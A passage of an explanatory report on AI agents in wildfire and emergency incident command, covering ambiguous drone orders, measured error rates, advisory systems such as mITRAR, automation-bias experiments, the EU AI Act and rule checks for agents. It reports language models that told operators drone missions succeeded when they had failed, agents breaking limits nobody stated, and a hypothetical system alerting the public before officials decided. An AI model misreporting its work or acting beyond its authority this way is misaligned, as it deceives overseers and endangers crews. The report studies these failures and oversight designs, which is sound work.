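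The summaries serve as the system's memory. After ordering "Move drone 5 to the main building", an operator can say "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone", and the coordinator can work out which drone "it" is. But a false entry would affect later orders. If the summary records drone 5 as being at the main building when it stopped halfway, the system may look for a landing zone near the wrong place.

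The position paper presents a functional prototype but reports no measured trial. The researchers have demonstrated live control of ground robots and drones, and developed their ideas with Danish and Spanish emergency services. But they give no figures for how often the coordinator misreads an order or an operator approves a bad preview.

### "Hold the east side until the crew is clear"

At 3:50 p.m. an engine crew is working between the back fences and the eastern edge of the fire. The drone manager radios the operator: "Hold the east side until the crew is clear." The operator could reasonably take this in at least four ways:

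- Keep the camera drones hovering over the fire's eastern edge and watch the crew until it leaves.
- Use the foam drones to stop the fire at its eastern edge while the crew withdraws.
- Hold off on foam drops along the eastern edge until the crew has left.
- Keep all five drones east of the street, out of the helicopter's way, until the crew has left.

Two of these conflict, since one has the drones drop foam near the crew and the other forbids it. Having the operator approve each drop does not protect the crew if the operator has misunderstood the order. Other words in the order are also ambiguous. "The crew" might mean the one on the northern flank, and "clear" might mean behind the fences or out of the street. Nobody has settled who will declare "clear" or what the drones should do after that.

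*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) sorts unclear instructions into linguistic, contextual, procedural and safety-critical types. This order fits all four types because "hold" has several meanings, "the east side" depends on context, the next step is missing, and a wrong guess could injure someone. The surgical system produces a short message about the main problem, such as a request to specify the location of the tissue to be cut.

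The usual protection on the radio is read-back, in which the receiver repeats the order and the sender confirms or corrects it. Word-for-word repetition catches a mishearing, such as "west" for "east", but in this case the manager would hear the same ambiguous sentence and confirm it. The operator needs to read back the meaning: "No foam on the fire's east edge until you tell me the engine crew is behind the fences." A manager who had wanted foam there would notice the mistake.

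Software that displays a transcript likewise shows only that it recognised the words. A useful read-back comes from the goal the drones will execute, such as "no drops inside this marked area until the manager reports the engine crew clear". The operator can then compare that goal with what the manager meant.

Some systems confirm less than this. The robot in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts only after the speaker ends with the word "execute". This rule prevents the robot from acting on half a sentence, but doesn't check whether it interpreted the order correctly.

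Standard wording would prevent some of these errors. In April 2026 the Fire Management Board (2026), an American interagency body, directed fire organisations to standardise their terms for wildfires and suppression strategies and to update their software to match. This helps anyone building a translator, though it probably won't fix the meaning of everyday radio words such as "hold".

A fixed list of items can help too. NWCG's pocket guide *IRPG 2025* (2025) lists what the first person at a fire should report, including its location, size, access routes and special hazards. A similar list for drone orders could require an end condition and the name of the person who declares it.

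### Measured errors

Recognising speech is the easier part of the job in quiet conditions. In the "execute" study, three people each gave 30 commands, and the robot correctly recognised and passed on 97.9% of them on average. The mistakes came in longer, multi-step instructions.

Results for carrying out commands are more mixed. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) reports 96% success over 20 scenarios, but its separate rates for interpreting, assigning and executing the task are all lower, so the overall figure is hard to interpret. The industrial robot in *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) completed 39 of 50 commands. Its language model often confused "back" meaning an earlier answer with "back" meaning a direction.

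Accuracy is considerably lower for spoken orders to groups of drones. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, generated synthetic commands in 11 accents and passed them through speech recognition and a small language model. The system got both the action and the drone right 70% of the time with clean audio and 63% with background noise. Without extra instructions for handling words that sound alike, it got both right 51% and 42% of the time, respectively.

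The worst errors involved critical commands, such as aborting a mission or landing. Even with the extra instructions, the system wrongly executed these at rates of 7% in clean audio and 15% in noise. "Halt" was a problem because it could mean suspend, which makes a drone hover, or abort, which makes it return or land.

Ameri and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by leaving the drone's name out of 15% of commands and corrupting some others. Some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. Their design requires confirmation for critical commands however high the model's confidence, but the test had no human operators to reject mistakes. The system nearly always recognised "altitude" but often missed "zoom", so agencies could choose command words partly by how distinct they sound.

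Typing the order removes the speech problem but leaves others. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, ran 1,037 scored trials, mostly in simulation, in which language models flew drones from typed instructions. The models failed 123 trials (12%), and in 62 of those they reported success to the operator. In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the model treated a drone's acceptance of a movement command as its arrival. One model reported its mission complete while giving the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point. In 30 of the 62 false reports, the models were repeating a message from the researchers' own server, so they weren't the only cause.

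The models had particular trouble with timing. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds in 110 simulated flights, and only 26 of the hovers were within two seconds of that. Across all flights, the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock and could wait only by making more calls to the drone's software. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review, finds similar weaknesses with numbers, timing and long instructions. An order that runs until 4:15 should therefore rely on a timer in ordinary software, which NAMUR's scheduling tools could provide.

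Coordinating several drones makes the task harder still. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on 1,500 simulated tasks, and their best combination of model and planning software completed 70%. It passed 98% of basic operations but only 54% of tasks that required several drones to work together. It often did most of a job but missed one required drone or target. The same planning software completed 58% of all tasks with a weaker model, so these figures may improve quickly as models do. None of the studies used recorded fireground radio traffic or working incident commanders. Their success rates can't be compared directly because the tasks differ.

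The most worrying result for emergency orders comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 48 office and command-line tasks, sometimes with full instructions and sometimes with information removed. Given full instructions, the agents obeyed the task's limits in 98.7% of runs. When the limits were left out, they still finished 77.5% of the tasks but kept within the limits in only 4.7% of runs. The test was demanding because the agents had tools that could break rules nobody had told them about. Still, they seldom asked for clarification, and the researchers estimate that answering the questions they did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. A drone operator who leaves the 200-foot ceiling out of an order shouldn't count on the software to ask about it.

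## Software agents that advise the commander

A software agent at the command post merges reports, maps and sensor readings into one picture, forecasts what will happen next, and drafts options or parts of the incident action plan. A person then adopts, changes or rejects the draft.

Suppose that at 4 p.m. the planning section's agent forecasts that the fire on the town's edge will reach the back fences at 5:10. The agent drafts an assignment that moves an engine crew from the northern flank to the last street. The planning section chief checks the forecast, asks the operations section chief whether the flank can spare a crew, and takes the proposal to the commander.

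On a large incident, ICS gives these jobs to several people.

| Job | What the agent does | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge information | Puts fire maps, weather, crews and equipment on one display | Situation unit leader and resources unit leader, both in the planning section |
| Forecast | Estimates where the fire will go and when | Fire behaviour analyst, a technical specialist |
| Draft options | Proposes tactics and the crews to carry them out | Operations section chief |
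| Draft the plan | Fills in assignments for the next operational period | Planning section chief |
| Decide | Nothing | Incident commander |

The people in the right-hand column can question each other. For example, an operations chief who doubts a forecast can ask the analyst about it. If an agent does the first four jobs in one run, those conversations don't happen unless somebody checks its work between steps. The operations chief should also see the tactical assignments that the town's agent drafts before the commander does.

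Without such checks, errors in a weak forecast can carry over into the advice. Caron, Noura and colleagues worked with a French fire service on a system in which forecasting models estimate the day's fire risk and language models write a report from the estimates (*Proof of Concept*, 2026). Caron, Guyeux and colleagues found that the combined system inherited the weaknesses of its forecasts instead of correcting them (*Risk Is Not the Target*, 2026). They checked whether higher risk scores went with more fires, longer interventions and more units sent out. An existing expert index, based mainly on weather, gave the most balanced results across the scale.

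### mITRAR

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) are developing mITRAR, an advisory system for wildfires. They had begun combining readings from many independent sensors before the Eaton Fire devastated Altadena and parts of Pasadena in January 2025. After the fire, they concentrated on detecting and fighting wildfires.

Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a system in which palm-sized sensors along the edge of wild land measure temperature, humidity, wind, gases and particles, and detect light from flames. An alert would automatically launch a scout drone from a nearby agency to rule out a false alarm and find the fire's exact position. The system would then combine the drone's data with the locations of crews and engines and the water left in each engine, and offer the fire chief several responses.

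The forecasts depend on local wind. According to Caltech, satellite weather data is accurate only down to about 1,000 feet above the ground, and below that hills, canyons and buildings change the wind considerably. mITRAR feeds readings from sensors and crews into models of air flow to predict conditions at the fire. When the wind shifts, the software updates the forecast and generates new options, such as dropping suppressant elsewhere or diverting a crew.

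A chief can say "fire" to see the predicted spread at different times, or ask for the reasoning behind a suggestion. In Caltech's example, the reason given is that two engines are low on water and no helicopter is available. This explanation is useful, and a chief can check it by radio, but it doesn't include the other plans the software evaluated and rejected.

Each agency would set its own protocols and teach the system its preferences by showing how it would respond to simulated incidents. The system's options should then look familiar to the agency's commanders, but the system may also repeat the agency's habits at a fire unlike any the agency simulated.

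On May 21, 2026, the team demonstrated mITRAR to Southern California fire agencies at San Bernardino International Airport. A sensor detected smoke from several feet away, a scout drone flew to the scene, and mITRAR offered several responses. The decision-maker chose a heavy-lift drone, which found the target and released its water. Jon O'Brien, a chief deputy at the Los Angeles County Fire Department, saw "tremendous potential" in constantly updated forecasts for a fire like Eaton, where high winds kept aircraft from reporting the fire's progress. But this was a controlled demonstration, and Caltech's account includes no figures on how accurate the forecasts are or whether the options improve commanders' decisions.

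Caltech's *Technology Platform* promises clear options "without replacing the fire commander's judgment". This fairly describes the water drop, which a person chose, but it fits the scout drone less well because the drone launches before any commander has made a decision.

SustainabilityHQ's *Agentic AI Aims to Cut Down Emergency Response Time When Disasters Strike* describes a similar commercial system, C2AI, which the defence contractor Leidos and the chipmaker NVIDIA are building. Its agents propose courses of action based on FEMA's procedures or an agency's own, and staff confirm or adapt the proposals.

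### GICoordinator, a design from 2014

*Design of a GIS-based Assistant Software Agent for the Incident Commander* (Nourjou, Hatayama and colleagues, 2014) proposed GICoordinator, a program for urban search and rescue built around a digital map and a database. The commander first set an objective and broke it into goals in order of priority. The software then assigned teams to those goals, scheduled where each would work and when it would start and finish, and estimated how many tasks it would complete, while the teams made the tactical choices.

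The commander could choose from a set of possible assignments or tell the software to search for the best one. During the operation, the software could also decide on its own to release a team from a goal. It could recommend changes to the commander's strategy as well, a function Nourjou and colleagues included because they thought a bad strategy could lead to catastrophe.

GICoordinator could not gather or merge data from other systems, which is the first thing mITRAR does. The 2014 paper presents a design and reports no trial. In that design, the commander had to form a strategy before seeing any of the software's suggestions, whereas with mITRAR the commander may start by choosing from a list.

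### AI4Fire

Language models could do much of the merging, forecasting and drafting in a modern agent. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,446 items across five wildfire tasks. Six main models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, answered each item twice, once with the task alone and once with one extra piece of information. The study also ran 29 other models and compared the results with simple rules that need no language model.

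| Task | Items | Extra information | Six models without it | Six models with it | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find smoke in camera images | 196 | An earlier smoke-free image | 51–64% of smoke found | 55–74% | 92%, by comparing the two images |
| Answer questions about aerial fire images | 408 | A summary of temperatures | 53–65% correct | 54–66% | 63%, by giving the commonest answer |
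| Forecast fire danger | 386 | Monthly climate averages | 0.49–0.70 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.65, from temperature |
| Forecast tomorrow's staffing at a fire | 300 | Up to six similar days at past fires | Error of 0.16–0.19 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.15, by repeating today's number |
| Answer questions about past fires | 156 | Access to a database | 0–16% correct | 88.5–100% | 14%, by always giving the same answer |

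The fire-danger score measures how well a model ranks dangerous cases above safe ones, and a perfect score is 1. The staffing error is the prediction error as a share of that fire's average staffing, so lower is better. The smoke rule also raised false alarms on 43% of the clear images, and it did little better than chance once the researchers evened out the time between the paired images.

Database access made by far the largest difference. An agent that can search incident records is likely to answer factual questions about them well, though two of the models sometimes failed because they guessed the wrong date format. The models were much weaker at forecasting. No main model predicted staffing better than simply assuming that tomorrow's number would match today's, and examples from similar fires made five of the six worse. Two models mostly multiplied today's number by the median change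 in the examples. Better-matched examples removed most of the harm. A planning chief can apply the same test by comparing the agent's staffing forecast with today's count and asking for a reason if they differ.

The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. About 34% of the fire-danger cases were fires, but the instructions didn't include this rate, and two models predicted fire in only 4% and 6% of cases. Given the rate, these models predicted fire in 25% and 17% of cases. A commander can't provide the rate during a real incident, because nobody knows it in advance.

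Some errors came from the data. In 67 images from a real fire, the recorded temperature went no higher than 187.4 °C. This was below the dataset's 200 °C threshold for active fire, so these images were labelled as smouldering or free of fire. An agent that relied on such readings could tell a commander that a burning slope was safe.

Zhao and colleagues tested one model at a time, so their results don't cover teams of agents that pass work to each other. They also left out structure fires because they found no usable public dataset. This gap matters at a town's edge, where a wildfire becomes a structure fire as soon as a house ignites. They did not compare the models with human experts, and their automatic scoring did not check whether advice would endanger firefighters. They gave the models no worked examples and did not adjust their reasoning settings, so a carefully built agent could do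 better.

### Authority without rank

The commander approves the incident action plan whether a person or a program drafted it, so adding an agent doesn't change the organisation chart. But the agent can gain influence by determining which options the commander sees. Suppose the town's agent offers two ways to protect the last street, moving the engine crew from the northern flank or moving the helicopter. Asking the next county for more engines might be better than either, but the agent lists only resources that have already checked in. The commander can still request those engines, but has to think of it without being prompted.

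Experienced responders often choose a response without comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders recognise a type of situation and use the response that fits it. Interviews with 25 ambulance clinicians in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) suggest that they work in much the same way, going straight from recognising a situation to following a protocol. A commander who decides like this may take the first plausible option on the screen, so the order in which the agent lists options can affect the decision.

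Time pressure also encourages commanders to accept the existing draft. Accepting it takes seconds, while replacing it may mean a new map, new assignments and another round of radio calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

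Overruling the software can also have social consequences. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked emergency clinicians about AI recommendations for treating injured children. Some feared that going against a recommendation would make their team distrust them or lead to legal trouble.

An agent can also bypass the commander by informing people directly. Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a hypothetical flood in which a forecasting system alerts residents' phones and a navigation app sends them along evacuation routes before officials have issued a warning. The officials still have the authority to order an evacuation, but it has already begun. The same could happen on a smaller scale in the town if the agent sends a crew the 5:10 forecast and the crew starts to leave before its supervisor has decided anything.

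### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. The best recent measurements of both come from medicine and the military, and none of the experiments below tested incident commanders.

In the closest large experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged how urgently remote patients needed care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and notes on the patient's data had little effect even when they contradicted it.

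Experience reduces the tendency to follow wrong advice from software but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

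Other experiments found much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the advice. The 7% rate is not comparable with the radiologists' figures, since it counts only correct judgments that the experts later abandoned.

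*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. Across all trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Training may explain the difference, although the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar.

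Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that AI input made no detectable difference in experiments on battlefield decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could see for themselves. A commander inside a command post often can't see the fire, so the medical results are probably the better guide.

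Short trials may also underestimate over-reliance. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance increased as people used a system repeatedly, even when the sessions were short and spread out. In two further studies, people used AI advice sensibly on easy decisions but relied on it too much on hard ones, which are the decisions a commander is most likely to want help with.

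### Remedies and their results

One remedy is to show how certain the software is. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, while written explanations did not change how much they relied on it. The cadets responded to a similar signal, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether a particular answer was correct. Showing confidence helps only if the figure is reliable, and the language models in AI4Fire often gave poor confidence figures.

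Designers can also give people the information behind a recommendation. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports that this improved performance and reduced over-reliance, and that participants could tell when not to trust the advice. Hiding the reasoning can lead people to rely on the advice too little. In a simulated emergency in *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), experts who could not see an AI's reasoning ignored its suggestions or redid the work themselves. The simulation ended with 119.5 casualties, against 31.5 with the full system. The developers tested their own design, so the size of that gap needs independent confirmation.

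Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated trauma cases, each with about 90 seconds of spoken information and 30 more seconds to decide. A display that only organised the information did not significantly improve their decisions. When the display also gave a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no AI help, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

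The recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already decided. This timing limited both the harm from wrong recommendations and the benefit from correct ones. Only two answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation. Fifteen changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, but 51 wrong answers that clinicians had chosen earlier stayed wrong.

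Offering rival options is the least tested of these remedies. mITRAR offers them, but Caltech has not reported how this compares with offering a single recommendation. If two options rely on the same bad wind forecast, comparing them is a poor way to catch the error. A more useful rival option would start from a different assumption, such as the wind turning an hour earlier.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues found that people asked to make their own judgment before seeing AI advice are less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and find such systems less useful. In one experiment, people with little time tended to stay with their first answer. In another, people under time pressure decided faster and about as accurately when they saw the advice first. None of the participants in these two experiments were experts in the task.

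Forming a judgment before seeing the agent's forecast therefore suits the planning meeting better than the first minutes of a fire. At the meeting, the town's planning section chief could mark on a map where they expect the fire to be in an hour, then open the agent's forecast for the next operational period. If the two disagree, there is time to find out why. When a crew needs to know at once which way to leave, the chief should look at the forecast first and check it against what the crew can see.

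## Writing law and procedure as checks on what an agent may do

After the town's chief approves a plan, the drones carrying it out are still subject to limits that the chief did not set and often cannot lift. Human responders learn these limits through training, but software applies only those that someone has turned into checks it can run. An agency therefore has to find the relevant rules, write them precisely and decide which takes precedence when two conflict.

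### Where the limits come from

An incident commander can pass on only the authority they hold. The chief's delegation covers the town, so a drone that follows the fire half a mile north into the national forest has left the area the chief commands, even if the chief sent it there. The delegation may also cap spending, which matters if a software agent can request contract aircraft.

Aviation law limits an incident commander's authority over drone flights. In the United States, most small public-agency drones fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) rules, or under a certificate that the FAA issues to an agency for particular operations. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Public Agency UAS Operations and Policy Manual Template* (2026), which reflects the law as of June 9, 2026, gives the remote pilot in command "final authority over the safe conduct of a flight". The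 pilot may cancel, postpone, change or end a flight because of weather, airspace, aircraft condition or crew readiness.

This authority is mainly a power to stop, and a pilot cannot use it to choose a new mission. Control software should therefore accept the pilot's order to stop without anyone else's approval, but accept the pilot's order to go only if it falls within an assignment. No message from higher in the chain of command should be able to cancel the pilot's stop.

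Some flights also need permission before an order to fly them is valid. Under the Oregon template, one pilot may fly several drones at once, or fly beyond visual line of sight, only if Part 107, a waiver or another FAA authorisation allows it. The county operator with five drones would need that authorisation. In Oregon, the foam drones would also need the state aviation department's permission to drop anything. The template defines a small drone as one weighing less than 55 pounds at takeoff, including its load, so a drone that qualifies when empty could be too heavy with a full tank.

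The FAA has written a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The final version went to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so operators still depend on the existing rules and waivers. The FAA's 2025 proposal relied on an operations supervisor and flight coordinators instead of a certificated pilot for each flight. If the final rule keeps that approach, checks that require the pilot's consent will have to require someone else's instead.

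Standing procedures add further checks. NIFC's *Policy and Documentation Relevant to the Interagency UAS Program* lists Part 107, the NWCG standards, an Interior Department policy and several Forest Service documents. The Oregon template requires agencies that fly together to settle who has operational control, meaning "authority over initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". They decide this by asking who ordered the aircraft, who pays for it, who directs it and who benefits. At the town's fire, the town requested the drones and benefits from them, but the county flies them, so the two agencies must name a lead before launch.

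Privacy rules limit what the drones may record. Under the template, agencies may collect only the data a mission needs, and general surveillance of homes and private property is prohibited. Filming back gardens is justified while a drone is searching them for residents, but recording is much harder to justify as the drone flies home over other streets. Agencies also can't safely delete everything afterwards by default, because public records law may require them to keep flight logs and video.

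### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, setting dispatch priorities, and triaging emergency patients. Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

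These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems. The EU postponed the rules partly because its standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October 2026 those bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The amendment that postponed the rules took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include those of most fire services, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

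The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include several examples close to incident command.

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a wildfire will develop, and dispatches responders or clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Models how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside this category |
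| Interprets weather risks before a probable emergency to help place crews, with analysts and the commander confirming the priorities | Within the category but exempt, as preparatory work |
| Combines data from responders, drones and sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Within the category but exempt, as narrow procedural and preparatory work |

In Europe, the town's planning agent would probably be classed as high-risk because it proposes moving an engine crew to the last street. It probably would not be if it only forecast that the fire will reach the back fences at 5:10. But an operations chief who reads that forecast may well move the same crew, so the two versions differ more in law than in practice.

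According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding a human approver does not change whether a system is high-risk under the draft, although the rules for high-risk systems require human involvement. The wildfire system in the Commission's high-risk example supports staff and doesn't replace their decisions. The exempt weather tool also leaves decisions to people, but the Commission treats its output as preparation for their assessment. It will be hard to separate such preparation from decision support when an agent prepares information and drafts assignments in the same run.

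The guidelines may still change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that even the final version won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

To turn such rules into software, engineers commonly sort them into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. An obligation states what an agent must do, a permission what it may do, and a prohibition what it must not do. Each rule also needs to specify whom it covers and when it applies. The town's fire might have these:

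| Kind | Agent | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Camera drones | Alert the operator | The drone detects a person |
| Permission | Camera drones | Choose a route | The route stays inside the assigned airspace |
| Prohibition | All drones | Do not fly above 200 feet | The helicopter is working overhead |
| Prohibition | Camera drones | Do not record private gardens | The drone is not searching for residents |
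| Prohibition | Foam drones | Do not drop within 150 feet of a person | Always |

A permission can mean that no rule forbids an action, or it can be an express exception to a prohibition. NIFC's policy page describes an exception of this kind, from January 2020, when the Secretary of the Interior temporarily halted the department's non-emergency drone flights. Emergency flights could continue, but crews had to follow instructions for waivers and reporting. Software applying the order would have needed to record both the exception and those instructions, or it could have blocked legitimate emergency work or omitted the required paperwork.

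When rules conflict, the software needs an order of priority. The Oregon template puts laws, FAA authorisations and court orders above the agency's own manual. Between rules of the same rank, lawyers usually let a specific rule override a general one and a later rule replace an earlier one. These principles can conflict, so the software has to compare the rank of the sources first. Otherwise a new, specific order from the chief would override an old, general aviation law.

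Suppose the operator tells a camera drone to keep a resident in view, but smoke blocks the camera. The drone could see over the smoke from 250 feet, but that would put it in the helicopter's airspace. The altitude limit has priority, so the drone stays below 200 feet and may lose sight of the resident. It must still alert the operator and give the resident's last known position, because that duty doesn't conflict with the limit. If two rules have equal rank and neither is more specific or more recent, the software should ask a person to choose.

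### Act, ask or refuse

An agent can run a simple test before each action. It may act only if all four of these conditions hold:

- **Authority:** whoever issued the order has authority over the agent.
- **Assignment:** the action falls within the agent's current assignment.
- **Prohibitions:** no prohibition applies.
- **Approvals:** every required approval is present and unexpired.

The agent acts if all four conditions hold. It refuses if the issuer clearly lacks authority, the action is clearly outside the assignment, or a prohibition clearly applies. Otherwise it asks, because a fact is unknown or someone still has to approve the action.

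The operator's approval can satisfy a requirement for approval, but it can't lift a prohibition unless the rule gives the operator that power. Otherwise, pressing "approve" would switch off every other check.

At 4:20 p.m. the crew loads one of the foam drones with retardant, a chemical mixture that slows the burning of vegetation. The drone lines up to drop the retardant on dry grass between the back fences and the fire, near an engine crew. The distances and time limits here are illustrative.

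| Condition | Facts at 4:20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The county operator, who controls the drone, gave the order | Pass |
| Assignment | The air operations branch assigned this strip for drops until 4:45 | Pass |
| Prohibitions | The nearest person is a firefighter 250 feet away, according to a ten-second-old tracker reading and a camera scan | Pass |
| Approvals | The operator approved this drop at 4:19 for two minutes, and the aerial supervisor's clearance lasts until 4:30 | Pass |

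The result is "act". If the firefighter instead walks back to collect a hose and is 100 feet from the drop line, the authority, assignment and approvals are the same, but the 150-foot prohibition applies and the result is "refuse". The operator's approval is still valid at 4:20, but the operator gave it before the firefighter moved, so the software needs to run the test again immediately before it opens the tank.

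If the firefighter's tracker had instead sent no signal for five minutes, the result would be "ask". The drone should keep its load and stay clear of the crew while it waits. It should ask for the missing fact, such as "Where is the firefighter who was beside the engine?" Asking only "Approve drop?" could get a quick yes from an operator who doesn't know the tracker has failed. If the planning agent had ordered the drop, the result would be "refuse", because that agent has no authority over the drones.

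### Human approval for every public alert

In April 2026, Akarma, Syed and colleagues built a condition of this kind into a simulated wildfire-monitoring system (*Governance-Constrained Agentic AI*). Drones, ground sensors and satellites look for fires, and software decides where to send the drones and when to request a public alert. The alert goes out if and only if the software's confidence exceeds a threshold and an authorised person has approved it.

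The researchers model the work as a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a series of choices whose results are uncertain, made by an agent that can't see the whole situation. In this case the situation consists of the heat across the landscape, the weather, the fire risk, and the drones' positions and batteries. The software can't observe an ignition directly, so it estimates how likely one is in each area and updates the estimate as readings arrive. It can move drones, check a suspicious reading or request an alert. The aim is to keep the expected value of this sum as low as possible:

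α × detection delay + β × false public alerts + γ × resources used

The weights α, β and γ set how much each term in the sum matters. The approval requirement is a constraint, so it rules out an unapproved alert however much time that alert would save. If it were another term in the sum, the software could skip approval whenever the time saved outweighed the penalty. The full problem takes too much computation to solve exactly, so the researchers used a simpler method that sends drones towards high-risk areas, and they enforced the approval requirement separately.

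When a sensor gives a suspicious reading, the software combines it with readings from other sensors. If its confidence is high enough, it sends drones to collect independent evidence. It requests human review only if confidence then passes a higher threshold. The reviewer's digital signature goes to a blockchain, a record that several agencies hold jointly so that none of them can alter it alone. A program on the blockchain checks the signature and the confidence before releasing the alert.

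The simulation used a grid of 100 by 100 cells and ran for 3,000 ten-second steps, or just over eight hours. The researchers added false signals and heat sources that were not fires, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The full design had a false alert rate of 6%. Removing only the human approval raised it to 22%, so approval accounts for much of the improvement. But the reviewers were simulated too. They took 30 seconds on average, and the paper gives no error rate for them, so the result may not carry over to people who misread a thermal image.

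The approval system added less than 5% to the time needed to detect a fire, though elsewhere the paper puts its share of detection time at no more than 8%. But human review took about 28% of the total time before the public received an alert, and the blockchain took about 12%. The combined 40% matters more to residents, who can't act on a detection until they hear about it. When suspicious readings became five times as frequent, the blockchain's delay rose by 35%. The paper doesn't report whether the reviewers also slowed down, as real ones probably would with five times as many requests.

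Akarma and colleagues also give an upper limit for the average detection delay:

A / (vN) + Δ

Here A is the area, N is the number of drones, v is their speed and Δ is the longest communication delay. Doubling the number of drones halves the first term. The formula treats the strip each drone can see as one unit wide and leaves out the time a person needs to approve the alert.

The design assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that fewer than a third of the computers maintaining the blockchain are faulty or hostile, and that reviewers keep their digital keys safe. The first assumption is the least likely to hold at a wildfire, where networks often fail, and the researchers acknowledge that poor connections would delay alerts. They also describe a "human oracle risk", meaning that the blockchain can prove who approved an alert but not that the approval was right. They suggest requiring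 several signatures, which would probably add more delay.

The words "if and only if" also prevent a fire chief who can see flames from sending an alert through this system while the software's confidence is below the threshold. The town would need a separate way for officials to warn people.

### Hazardous-materials review with an override

A rule can also name the person who may set it aside. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design for groups of language-model agents. In one example, set in a large disaster, sensors detect a chemical release at a building already due for medical evacuation, and a coordinating program adds an agent that specialises in hazardous materials. From then on, evacuation recommendations must pass a hazardous-materials review before dispatch, unless the human commander uses emergency authority to override the requirement.

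The evacuation order always needs the commander's approval. In the example, the new agent can't identify the chemical and consults another agency's agent. The system then recommends evacuating several city blocks, and the commander approves the plan but adds another block.

The review is meant to catch evacuation routes that would take people through the chemical cloud. The commander can override it because, if nobody can identify the chemical, waiting for the review could leave people inside the cloud. The rule gives this decision to the commander, so the software only has to confirm that the override came from the commander, not judge whether the emergency justifies skipping the review. A working version of the rule should also state whether an override covers one recommendation or all of them, and when it expires.

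Luo and Leon-Garcia write these limits in a file separate from the agents' instructions. The file lists which tools and data each agent may use, which actions need human approval, and which new agents the coordinating program may add. That program can propose changes, but a separate program with fixed rules checks each proposal against the file, so the coordinating program can't give itself more authority.

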